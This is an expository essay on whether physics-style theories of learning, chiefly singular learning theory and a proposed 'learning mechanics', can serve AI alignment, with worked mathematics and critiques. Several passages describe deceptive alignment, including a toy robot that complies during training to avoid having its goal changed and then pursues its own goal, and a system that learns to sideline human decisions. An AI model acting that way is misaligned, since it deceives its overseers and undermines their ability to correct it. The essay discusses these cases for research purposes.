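# Can physics-style macroscopic theories of neural networks serve AI alignment?

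## Macroscopic theories of learning and the question put to them

A macroscopic theory of neural networks predicts a few aggregate quantities of a network or its training, such as the average error, without describing the individual weights. Such theories follow the example of physics, which lets an engineer design a boiler without knowing the position of any molecule of steam. Several research programmes pursue this idea. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function. Developmental interpretability uses its measures to track how internal structure forms during training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) proposes the name "learning mechanics" for a quantitative theory of the training process, modelled on the branches of mechanics.

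Researchers in all three programmes hope their work will help with AI alignment, the problem of making sure an AI system tries to do what people want. Critics answer that the dangerous part of a network may lie in the details these theories average away.

### What training settles and what it leaves open

A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$ from an input $x$, such as an image or a stretch of text, to an output. The parameters $\theta$, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model can have hundreds of billions of them. A loss $\ell$ scores the output on one example. For a language model it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

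$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

where $P$ is the distribution that the training data come from. In practice gradient descent repeats one small step, $\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$. Each step moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers $L$, the average loss on the data at hand, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move. Researchers can record every weight and every gradient along the way. Simon and colleagues therefore put the difficulty of a theory down to the complexity of the process and not to any opacity.

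The loss is an average, so it weights each mistake by how often it occurs. A mistake on one input in a million adds a millionth of its size to the loss, and behaviour on inputs that never appear in the data adds nothing. Two parameter settings can therefore have the same loss but act differently on inputs absent from the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution.

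Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. A disease with $\beta = 1.3$ and $D = 1$ starts out just like one with $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$, since both grow at 0.3 per day. But solving the model's equations gives a peak of about 3% of the population infected at once for the first disease and about 40% for the second. The forecaster fits the same model that generated the data, so the ambiguity does not come from using a wrong model, and more data from the same early weeks would hardly reduce it.

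The same thing happens in neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The team also fine-tuned 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All did the task about equally well, but the correlation between a version's gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in them ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

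The experiments used models from 2020, and the effect was uneven. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the spread among the ResNet copies was only about double the ordinary spread. Still, the experiments show that good average performance on the training distribution does not determine how a network behaves outside it. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) traces such differences to the algorithms and representations inside the networks. If this is right, a safety case needs evidence about that internal structure, either direct or from a measurable quantity that depends on it.

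### Coarse-graining, in a gas and in a network

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description of a system with one that has fewer variables, by averaging over the rest. A litre of air holds more than $10^{22}$ molecules, each with its own position and velocity. Their combined impacts on the walls produce the pressure. For most purposes, an engineer needs only the pressure $P$, volume $V$, temperature $T$ and amount of gas $n$, which are related by the ideal gas law $PV = nRT$ (where $R$ is a constant). Physicists derive the law for an infinite number of particles, but it also describes finite amounts of gas well. The law works because nearly every arrangement of the molecules with the same energy and volume gives nearly the same pressure, a property physicists call self-averaging.

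In learning, the pressure corresponds to the loss curve, which plots average loss against training time. The molecular positions correspond to the weights or, one level up, to circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a recognisable computation, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift. Within a family of architectures, the final loss falls as a power law in computing effort, amount of data and network size, and developers use these scaling laws to plan training runs. Simon and colleagues count the scaling laws among their best evidence that a theory is possible. They also concede that nobody can yet derive the exponents in advance for realistic settings, and that nobody has found a simple law for most macroscopic statistics.

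Physics has a systematic version of the procedure, called renormalisation. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes one step as removing all detail finer than a chosen resolution, then rescaling what remains so that it still gives the correct values for measurable large-scale quantities. Over many steps, some quantities grow in influence, and physicists call these relevant; those whose influence shrinks are called irrelevant. In a gas or a magnet, the scale is distance or energy. In a network, it could be the length of the text, the layer, or the size of a component's contribution to the output, and there is no agreed choice. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that networks fit the physics strictly, and they warn that a badly chosen scale could yield a cryptic description.

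Another difficulty is that whether a detail matters depends on the quantity of interest. A boiler-maker cares about pressure, so he can ignore the positions of individual molecules. Similarly, a circuit that switches on for one input in a billion is irrelevant to the loss, but it may be what a safety researcher cares about.

Three more terms from physics recur in this debate. A system is in equilibrium when its macroscopic quantities no longer drift. Simon and colleagues compare this to a network that has settled at a local minimum of the loss. A phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's large-scale properties as some condition varies smoothly, as when water freezes. An order parameter is a quantity that distinguishes the phases, typically by being zero in one and non-zero in the other. The magnetisation of iron, for example, is zero above a certain temperature. In singular learning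 theory's version of a phase transition, learning jumps from one region of parameter space to another according to a free energy that weighs loss against complexity. The local learning coefficient measures that complexity.

### What alignment researchers want to know

A low loss shows that a network does its task well on average. Alignment researchers want to know what goals or policies the network has learned, how it will act on inputs unlike its training data, and whether it would deceive the people who oversee it.

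*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) illustrates the problem of goals with a button and a lamp. In the training environment, the lamp turns on only when the button is pressed, always ten seconds later, and the system earns reward when the lamp is on. A system that pursues button presses and one that pursues light will both press the button as often as they can, so selection on behaviour cannot distinguish them. They behave differently only when somebody cuts the wire. The data do contain a clue that the reward is for light, because it arrives when the lamp turns on rather than when the button is pressed, but a training process that scores only the outputs does not use it.

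Deceptive alignment is a harder case. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve other goals later. The 2019 paper introduced the term for a hypothetical phenomenon and gives a toy example. A robot moves on a small grid for five rounds. Its developers want it to reach corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. The first two rounds are training, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, training will permanently change its goal to A. A robot that knows all this can maximize its visits to B by going to A twice and then to B three times, since going straight to B would get it only one visit. For the argument to hold, the model must have a goal that extends across training updates, understand something of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end.

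A model like this performs, by construction, as well in training as an honest one. Any macroscopic quantity that depends only on the outputs in training will be the same for both. A quantity that also depends on the internals, such as the shape of the loss around the solution, might differ, and much of the hope that singular learning theory can help with alignment rests on that possibility.

Even advocates of learning mechanics see a gap between it and these questions. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of a trained network's features and circuits, to biology. They assign capabilities, personality and goals to a third level, psychology, and place learning mechanics farthest from it. They expect learning mechanics to help with safety mostly indirectly, by giving regulators clearer terms and interpretability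 firmer foundations.

### Prediction, detection and assurance

How much the gap matters depends on how the theory is used. Before training, a developer might use it to predict what a planned run will produce. Scaling laws already predict the average loss, and a safety researcher would like to predict a dangerous skill or a bad goal in the same way. During training, a theory might help detect when something new has formed inside the network, so that people know which saved copy to examine. Before deployment, it might support assurance, an argument that this particular model is safe enough to release.

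These uses have different requirements. A scaling law can forecast the loss accurately without helping to find a rare circuit. A detector can be useful even if nobody knows what it has detected, as long as it does not raise the alarm too often. One that catches half of the dangerous changes is much better than none. An assurance argument that is right half the time is worth very little. Such an argument also has to cover the inputs the model will receive in use, including those designed to break it.

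The kind of claim a theory makes matters just as much. Suppose an engineer at a factory that makes steel pressure vessels bursts a thousand of them and reports that they fail at 40 bar on average and that fewer than one in a hundred fails below 30 bar. This is a typical-case claim, which is true on average, or with high probability, over a stated distribution, here the vessels that leave the factory. She could instead prove, from the strength of the steel, that every vessel with walls at least 10 mm thick and no crack deeper than 1 mm will withstand any pressure up to 20 bar. This is a worst-case guarantee, a bound that holds for every member of a stated set, including one picked by a saboteur. Or she could X-ray one vessel, find a crack at a weld and work out how each heating cycle lengthens it until the wall gives way. This is a mechanism-level account. For a network, such an account describes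 the internal computation by which that particular network produces its outputs.

Each can fail in a different way. The burst tests give no protection if the vessel in the boiler room came from a bad batch. The proof applies only if the inspection correctly shows that the vessel belongs to the stated set, and it may guarantee safety only at pressures too low to be useful. The account of the crack may be correct in every detail while nobody notices a second crack on the other side.

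D'Amour and colleagues show how much worse a network's worst-case error can be than its typical error. They analysed a two-layer network with random, fixed first-layer weights, in the limit of infinite size. Any two independent draws of those weights give networks with indistinguishable average error. Yet for either network, a small, constant shift of the inputs can about triple its error while hardly affecting the other's. Average error therefore doesn't reveal the direction in which each network is vulnerable. D'Amour and colleagues derived this weakness and its size using a large-system theory of the kind physicists favour, so macroscopic methods can identify weaknesses as well as predict average error. However, the theorem relies on knowing the exact weights of the network under attack.

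Simon and colleagues say explicitly that they prefer accurate average-case predictions to rigorous worst-case bounds. Greenspan and colleagues, who also start from physics, want their tools to bound the influence of the details that a coarse description discards.

There are four main views on whether macroscopic theories can serve alignment. Researchers in singular learning theory hold that the geometry of the loss around a solution reflects the structure inside the network, so measuring the geometry gives information about that structure. Advocates of learning mechanics and of renormalisation expect the methods of physics to give alignment the quantitative foundations it lacks. Their critics want guarantees that hold for every case in a stated set, or an account of the mechanism in the specific model that a company will release, and doubt that statistics of the typical network can supply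 either. Others think that testing models and fixing what goes wrong has worked well enough so far and may continue to work without much theory. These groups disagree partly about aims, but much of their disagreement is about questions that mathematics or experiment could settle. They dispute whether the loss geometry changes detectably when new structure forms, and whether a single macroscopic number can help predict how a network will behave. They also dispute whether results about typical networks apply to the one in use, whether averages can tell us about rare and dangerous acts, and whether the geometry of the posterior, the probability distribution over parameters given the data, makes deceptive alignment more or less likely. Most of the theory also concerns a single round of training on fixed data, whereas developers go on to change their models by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

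## The case from singular learning theory

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues made a case for applying singular learning theory to alignment in February 2025. Half of them work at Timaeus, a research organisation that applies the theory to AI safety. They argue that developers align models by choosing training data, which shape the structures inside a network, and that these structures determine how the network behaves in new situations. Alignment therefore needs a theory of how data shape structure and how structure determines behaviour. They also have a mathematical reason to worry even about data that describe the intended behaviour perfectly.

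### From data to structure to behaviour

The argument starts from the observation that developers align models by changing the data they learn from, not by setting their internal workings directly. In instruction tuning, they train a model on examples of instructions followed well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. In Constitutional AI, a written list of principles replaces many of those choices. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a 2025 talk by Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, adds that developers use the same techniques to make models more capable. For example, reinforcement learning produces a better reasoner when the reward comes from an automatic checker of mathematical answers, and a better-behaved assistant when it comes from a model of human preferences.

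Hoogland's reason for singling out data, when architecture and training method also matter, is that one architecture trained on two different datasets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations. Networks also tend to learn patterns in a particular order. Deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together, pick up the strongest correlations in the data first. Small language models first learn which word tends to follow which, then longer phrases, and later how to match nested brackets. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that some patterns in data are "deeper" than others, and that networks learn the deeper ones earlier and hold them more stably.

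Internal structure matters for behaviour because of underspecification, meaning that networks with equal training loss can differ internally and so behave differently outside the training data. A developer who shapes a model only through data therefore programs it indirectly, without knowing which structures the data will produce or how they will affect its behaviour later.

Some of the patterns may be unwanted. A system trained on enough of the world might learn that acquiring resources helps with almost any goal, or that human decisions are comparatively poor. If it learned the latter, it might sideline people without openly contradicting them. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who co-wrote the paper, described a related worry in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Arithmetic explains many things in the world, so much of the data leads a model to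 learn it. The good conduct that developers add afterwards explains much less of the data. If the data change, this shallower pattern may break, leaving a model that is still capable but no longer aligned. Murfet presents this as a question for theory to settle.

The argument covers methods that train a model. It applies less to filters and monitors placed around a trained model. Reinforcement learning complicates it because the model's own actions produce part of the data.

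### The free energy of a solution

Singular learning theory replaces gradient descent with an idealised Bayesian learner. The learner starts with a prior $\varphi(\theta)$, a probability density over all parameter settings. After $n$ samples, it multiplies the density at each setting by the probability which that setting gave to the data. This produces the posterior, whose density is proportional to $e^{-nL_n(\theta)}\varphi(\theta)$, where $L_n$ is the average loss on the samples. The share of the posterior that lies in a region $U$ of the parameter space $W$ is

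$$p_n(U)=\frac{Z_n(U)}{Z_n(W)},\qquad Z_n(U)=\int_U e^{-nL_n(\theta)}\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The free energy of the region is $F_n(U)=-\log Z_n(U)$, so a region with lower free energy holds more of the probability. (All logarithms here are natural unless marked otherwise.)

A region can have a large $Z_n$ because its parameters have low loss or because it contains many of them. Let $u$ be the point in $U$ with the lowest loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the prior-weighted volume of the points in $U$ whose loss exceeds that of $u$ by less than $\epsilon$. A point whose excess loss is well below $1/n$ contributes almost as much to $Z_n(U)$ as $u$ does, and one whose excess loss is well above $1/n$ contributes almost nothing. So $Z_n(U)$ is roughly $e^{-nL_n(u)}$ times $V(1/n)$.

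Watanabe proved that, under certain technical conditions, $V(\epsilon)$ shrinks like a power $\epsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\epsilon$ goes to zero, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Putting $\epsilon=1/n$ and taking minus the logarithm turns this power into $\lambda\log n$. The full expansion, as Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give it, is

$$F_n(U)=nL_n(u)+\lambda(u)\log n-(m(u)-1)\log\log n+O_p(1).$$

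The exponent $\lambda(u)$ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau et al., 2023) defined it, starting from Watanabe's coefficient for a whole model. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number that comes from the logarithmic factor, and $O_p(1)$ is a random remainder that does not grow with $n$.

Suppose the excess loss is a sum of $d$ squares, one for each parameter. The points with excess loss below $\epsilon$ form a ball of radius $\sqrt\epsilon$, whose volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda=d/2$. In Murfet's example, a model has ten parameters but the loss is a sum of only eight squares. The other two parameters don't affect the loss, so $\lambda$ is 4 instead of 5. A parameter that does affect the loss can also add less than 1/2 to $\lambda$. With one parameter and an excess loss of $\theta^4$, the loss is flatter near its minimum than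 a parabola, and $\lambda$ is 1/4.

Halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ divides the volume by $2^{\lambda}$. This means that $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter whose excess loss is half as large:

$$\lambda=-\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}.$$

A model is singular when its parameters and functions do not correspond one-to-one. Consider a tiny network that outputs $abx$ for an input $x$, when the right answer is always zero. The network is perfect whenever $a=0$ or $b=0$, so its perfect settings form two lines that cross at the origin. At the origin, changing either $a$ or $b$ alone keeps the output correct, but changing both does not. Classical statistics assumes a single best setting at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. When that assumption holds, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, and the two leading terms of the expansion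 become the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for comparing statistical models. The assumption would give this network $\lambda=1$, but the actual value is 1/2, with a multiplicity of 2 at the origin.

Simplicity in this theory thus means a small $\lambda$ rather than few parameters, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses. A huge network can settle on a simple solution if most changes to its weights make little difference. $\lambda$ also governs how well the idealised learner generalises. With enough data, its expected error on new samples from the same distribution exceeds the best attainable error by about $\lambda/n$.

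### When the simpler solution wins

Take two regions, $U$ around a solution $u$ and $V$ around a solution $v$. Subtracting their free energies gives the log-odds between them:

$$\log\frac{p_n(U)}{p_n(V)}\approx n\,\Delta\ell+\Delta\lambda\,\log n,$$

where $\Delta\ell=L_n(v)-L_n(u)$ and $\Delta\lambda=\lambda(v)-\lambda(u)$. If the losses are equal, the odds in favour of $U$ are about $n^{\Delta\lambda}$. With a million samples, a solution whose $\lambda$ is lower by 1 is a million times as probable. Watanabe calls the process internal model selection, because the learner in effect chooses between simpler and more complex models inside a single parameter space.

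The case that concerns Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues is one where $u$ is simpler but slightly less accurate. Then $\Delta\ell$ is negative, $\Delta\lambda$ is positive, and $U$ holds more of the probability as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n}<\frac{\Delta\lambda}{-\Delta\ell}.$$

Suppose $v$ has a loss lower by 0.001 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) and a $\lambda$ higher by 50. The right-hand side is then 50,000, which $n/\log n$ reaches at about 671,000 samples.

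| Samples $n$ | Loss term | Complexity term | Log-odds of $U$ over $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −10 | +461 | +451 |
| 50,000 | −50 | +541 | +491 |
| 600,000 | −600 | +665 | +65 |
| 671,000 | −671 | +671 | about 0 |
| 700,000 | −700 | +673 | −27 |
| 1,000,000 | −1,000 | +691 | −309 |

The lead of the simpler solution, $U$, grows until $n$ reaches 50,000 and then shrinks. Near the crossover, another 10,000 samples multiply the odds in favour of $V$ by about ten thousand. The learner therefore assigns almost all probability to $U$ for a long time, then switches to $V$ while the amount of data grows by only a few per cent.

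These numbers are invented, but researchers have computed real ones for very small networks. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a network that compresses six features into two dimensions, where a solution can represent the features as the corners of a polygon. A five-cornered solution has a loss of 0.06874 and a $\lambda$ of 7. A six-cornered one has a loss of 0.04819 and a $\lambda$ of 8.5. The second $\lambda$ is higher by 1.5 because the sixth corner fixes two weights and a bias that were free before, and each adds one half. Using these losses directly in the formula puts the crossover at about 445 samples.

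That figure is sensitive to the constant term, which depends on how much prior probability each region has. Murfet says this term is not negligible in this toy model at the sample sizes of the experiments. A constant of 3 nats in favour of the five-cornered solution would move the crossover to about 615.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the same reasoning to alignment. Even if developers specify the behaviour they want so well that the aligned solution is the unique minimum of the expected loss, that solution is probably complex, because human values involve many contingent rules and edge cases. A cruder rule that gives the right answer on most training inputs could have a much lower $\lambda$. With unlimited data the developers would get the aligned solution, but with finite data they may get a simplified version of it. Writing the specification more carefully would not help, because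 it is already correct. Compressing a model to run on a phone could make the problem worse, since it sacrifices some accuracy to reduce complexity.

Large language models train on trillions of tokens (pieces of text), far more than the 671,000 samples at this crossover. But the crossover comes later for a shortcut that fails only rarely, because it hardly raises the average loss. If the cruder rule adds one nat of loss on one input in a million, and the gap in $\lambda$ is still 50, the crossover comes at about a billion samples. The gap could also be far larger than 50 in a network with billions of parameters. The argument is therefore most worrying for misbehaviour that the training data rarely expose.

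Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and they do not estimate $\lambda$ for an aligned or a misaligned network. They base the claim that the misaligned solution is simpler on general considerations about human values. In a transformer experiment they cite, the simpler solution generalised while the more complex one had memorised its training tasks, so a preference for simplicity is not always harmful. They also assume that gradient descent tends to find what the posterior favours, with training steps standing in for samples. Some evidence supports this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

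### Phase transitions as moments to watch

The rapid switch from $U$ to $V$ is a phase transition in the theory's sense. In a classical model, the posterior gradually concentrates around one parameter setting as data accumulate. In a singular model, it can jump several times between qualitatively different solutions, usually to one with a lower loss and a higher $\lambda$. Murfet writes that, for large enough $n$, the main condition for such a jump is that the more accurate solution has the higher LLC. Proving this for realistic systems would be hard, but researchers can estimate and compare the two coefficients.

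Developmental interpretability grew out of this picture in mid-2023. Its founders chose to study transitions because they thought transitions were easy to spot and likely to take similar forms in different networks. They hoped evaluators could use a detected transition to decide when and where to look, and that in the best case developers could step in before a dangerous capability or a bad goal formed.

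An early reader of the proposal thought it undersold the case and added an argument about prediction. Between transitions, a network changes slowly, so people watching it can see where its behaviour is heading and have time to react. At a transition, the network changes suddenly and past trends no longer predict its behaviour, so tests on earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the network) might give no warning. On this argument, transitions are the points in training that matter most for safety.

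Detection might also reduce the work that interpretability requires. Hoogland compares training to the growth of a zebrafish embryo, in which cells branch into more and more specialised types. There are far fewer branchings than possible end states, so researchers who studied the branchings would have much less to cover.

Murfet argues that a large model can go through transitions even though its loss usually falls smoothly, because it learns many things at once. While one circuit is forming, other parts of the network may be steadily memorising the names of American presidents, so the total loss looks smooth. He therefore expects most transitions to be confined to some of the weights or some of the data. A researcher could look for them by freezing every weight outside one component, such as a single attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text), and tracking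 that component's LLC.

The programme's founders worked from the hypothesis that enough structure forms in phase transitions to organise the study of networks around these transitions, though they did not claim that all structure forms this way. They also acknowledged that the theory describes how a distribution over parameters changes as samples accumulate, whereas a training run moves a single setting of the parameters through time, and physicists do not speak of a phase transition in a single particle. When a colleague first asked Murfet whether singular learning theory could help with alignment, he said no. By 2024 he thought the idea much less speculative, but he still considered it unclear whether phase transitions matter in very large models.

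### Reading structure and writing it

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose using a theory of this kind for interpretability, which they call "learning to read", and for the deliberate design of training data, which they call "learning to write".

Reading depends on a hypothesis called structural Bayesianism, which holds that the shape of the posterior around a trained network reflects the algorithm inside it. Hoogland gives the simple example of a neuron that never switches on. Its output is always zero, so the weights that carry this output onwards can take any value without changing what the network does. The loss is therefore flat in those directions, which reflects the fact that the algorithm does not use the neuron. Other mechanisms should leave subtler traces, for example where a change in one weight can compensate for a change in another. If the hypothesis is right, a researcher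 could work backwards from measurements of the posterior's shape to the mechanism. At a minimum, Hoogland wants to be able to tell an aligned model from one that merely acts aligned during training.

Writing goes in the other direction, from a desired structure to the data that would produce it. The name for this is patterning, and Wang and Murfet give it a mathematical form. They summarise the network's structure by a list of measured quantities $\mu$, such as LLCs, and the training data by a list of mixture weights $h$. For small changes, the two are related by

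$$d\mu=\chi\,dh .$$

The entries of the matrix $\chi$ are called susceptibilities, after the physical quantity that measures how much a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field. Suppose one percentage point more source code in the data raises quantity A by 3 units and quantity B by 1, while one point more dialogue raises A by 1 and B by 2. To raise A by 5 and leave B unchanged, the developer would add two points of code and remove one point of dialogue. With thousands of quantities and kinds of data, there may be many solutions or none. Wang and Murfet then use $dh=\chi^{\dagger}d\mu$, where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\chi$, to find the smallest adjustment $dh$ that produces the desired change $d\mu$, if any does. The matrix also shows which changes no reweighting of the available data can produce.

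Changing the data also changes the LLC of each solution, which suggests a remedy when the misaligned solution is the simpler one. In the worked example, $U$ would lose its advantage at every sample size if new data raised the $\lambda$ of $u$ by 50 without changing the $\lambda$ of $v$ or either loss. Wang and Murfet report that such interventions work in simple experiments on a circuit that continues repeated text and on two competing ways of checking brackets. To apply the method to honesty, a developer would first need a measurable quantity that tracks honesty.

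### The steam-engine analogy

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of the steam engine to argue that testing models and correcting what goes wrong may not be enough. Tinkerers improved the engine for decades with little theory, and the Industrial Revolution began without thermodynamics. But engineers kept raising pressures and temperatures beyond their experience, and people died. Understanding heat then became necessary for safety. They make a similar point about nuclear reactors, which nobody could run safely without nuclear physics.

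Hoogland recounts how the boiler of a steam packet exploded at Norwich in 1817, killing ten people. A House of Commons select committee then recommended wrought iron in place of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests before use. He compares these measures to today's models designed to be easier to interpret, guardrails, and tests for dangerous capabilities before release. Thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of gases came decades later and explained the regularities that engineers had found by trial. Hoogland expects a theory of learning to explain scaling laws in the same way.

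The analogy supports the claim that theory eventually matters when a technology leaves familiar conditions. It is weaker as evidence that theory must come first. By Hoogland's own account, the committee could recommend valves and pressure tests long before the theory existed. The comparison also assumes that a theory of networks can be found. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues admit that it may be impossible to understand networks as well as safety requires. They reply that astronomers once thought it impossible to understand the interior of stars.

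### An objection from finite data

This mathematics describes what happens as the number of samples $n$ goes to infinity while the network stays the same size. The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts the theorems but doubts that they describe real networks. Because a network has so many parameters, the error in the expansion may be very large at a realistic $n$. Guaranteeing the prediction in the worst case might require $n$ to be exponential in some power of the parameter count.

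Vaintrob adds that the theorems require the flat directions to be exactly flat. Take one parameter with an excess loss of $\theta^4+10^{-6}\theta^2$. For tolerances well above $10^{-12}$, the first term dominates and the volume shrinks as if $\lambda$ were 1/4. For tolerances well below $10^{-12}$, the second term dominates and gives the true limit of 1/2, which is the classical value. Almost any small imperfection in the architecture or the data can have this effect. Some symmetries of a network are exact and survive such imperfections, but he considers their contribution small compared with the effects that researchers measure.

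Vaintrob concedes that worst-case errors often don't appear in practice, so he offers two cases where he thinks they do. In the first, a network learns modular addition, which wraps around like hours on a clock. A calculation, confirmed by experiments, shows that each neuron's weights behave like a random draw from a fixed distribution. The leading part of the free energy then comes from the large number of neurons rather than from a basin around any singular point. Its coefficient is a numerical integral, whereas $\lambda$ in Watanabe's theory is always a rational number. In the second case, a product of two narrower matrices approximates a large weight matrix. The theory would need some of the large matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, to be exactly zero and the rest to be clearly larger. In real networks they shrink gradually, and Vaintrob finds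 that the theory gets even the free energy's rate of growth wrong. He leaves out much of the mathematics for this case.

The main reply is that experimenters do not use the limiting $\lambda$. They use an estimate at a finite sample size:

$$\hat\lambda(\theta^*)=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\,[L_n(\theta)]-L_n(\theta^*)\right).$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the trained network, and the average is over parameters drawn from a version of the posterior concentrated near $\theta^*$. $\beta$ rescales the sample size, which sets how far the draws spread. In practice, researchers add random noise to gradient descent and record how much the loss rises as the weights move. If the excess loss is a sum of squares, each square contributes one half to the estimate. For $\theta^4+10^{-6}\theta^2$ with $n\beta$ equal to a million, the estimate is about 1/4, which differs from the theorem's value but correctly describes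 the loss at the scale that a million samples can resolve. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) applies the estimator throughout training, even at points that are not minima, where the theoretical LLC is undefined.

Murfet argues that the estimate makes sense without the asymptotic theory, as a measure of how perturbing the weights changes the loss. He trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute values, which he thinks are probably wrong for language models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that no theorem guarantees that the sampler used for the estimate converges, and that convergence is difficult to check when the true value is unknown.

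Vaintrob accepts the measurements and admires several of the results, but he objects to presenting them as confirmation of Watanabe's expansion. He would rather call $\hat\lambda$ a heat capacity, which in physics measures how a system's energy changes with temperature. LaMont and Wiggins had already drawn this parallel in *A correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017), where sample size corresponds to inverse temperature.

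If he is right, the measurements remain useful as instruments, but the argument about simple, misaligned solutions needs restating. Part of it holds at any sample size. $Z_n(U)$ is always exactly $e^{-nL_n(u)}$ times a factor that measures how much nearly optimal volume surrounds $u$, so a solution with more of this volume around it can outweigh a more accurate one whether or not the volume follows a power law. But nobody could then calculate the crossover for a real network from its losses and limiting coefficients alone, as the example with 671,000 samples did.

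## The case from a mechanics of learning and from renormalisation

Vaintrob doubts Watanabe's expansion but thinks physics can help. He co-wrote the agenda of Greenspan and colleagues, who want to adapt renormalisation to interpretability and hope to reach worst-case guarantees. Simon and colleagues want a broader theory, one that covers the whole training process, and they regard singular learning theory as another route to it. Unlike Greenspan and colleagues, they would be content with accurate predictions of averages.

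### Evidence that a mechanics of learning is possible

Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. In a two-layer linear network, for instance, they can calculate the S-shaped curve that the network follows as it learns each correlation in the data. Other networks become easier to describe as they grow, because at infinite width theorists only have to track the population of neurons as a whole. Some aggregate quantities follow simple empirical laws. Theorists can also separate the effects of some hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, from the rest of the process. Finally, networks built differently often end up alike. For example, image generators with different architectures turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

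One of the empirical laws concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. On a parabola with curvature $s$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta s$. If $s$ is above $2/\eta$, this factor is below $-1$, and the parameters overshoot further at every step. When researchers train ordinary networks on the full dataset at each step, the sharpness climbs to about $2/\eta$ and stays there. With a learning rate of 0.01, it settles near 200. Overshooting pushes the parameters towards flatter regions, which explains why the sharpness levels off, but theorists cannot yet explain why it climbs in realistic networks.

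Researchers are still finding new solvable cases. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) derives an exact law for a small network with a fixed activation pattern, meaning that each input keeps activating the same neurons. Five aggregate quantities are enough to predict how training proceeds. But each solvable case leaves something out, and Simon and colleagues say that no unified framework yet covers deep, nonlinear learning. Much of the work also assumes that a real network is a noisy approximation to an infinite one, which nobody has proved.

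### Tuning a large network on a small one

The most practical success is a rule for choosing a large network's learning rate from experiments on a small one. If a neuron adds up signals from $n$ neurons in the layer below, and each signal has a size of about 1, the size of the sum depends on the weights. The weights are random at the start of training, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If each weight has a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$, the sum of $n$ terms has a typical size of $\sqrt n\times 1/\sqrt n=1$, whatever the width.

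A training step, by contrast, moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, so the neuron's total input changes by about $n\eta$. A learning rate that suits a narrow network is therefore too large for a wide one. To keep the change the same at every width, the developer has to make $\eta$ proportional to $1/n$. A rate of 0.002 at width 256 becomes 0.0000625 at width 8,192.

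The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, applies this reasoning to the whole network. It writes the learning rate as $\eta=\eta_0 n^{c}$, where $\eta_0$ does not depend on the width $n$ and the exponent $c$ comes from theory. It also scales the final layer's weights by $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, which makes the earlier layers change more. According to the theory, scalings for which training is stable and has some effect allow only two kinds of behaviour at infinite width. The network's internal features either stay at their starting values or evolve, and μP is the scaling that makes them evolve.

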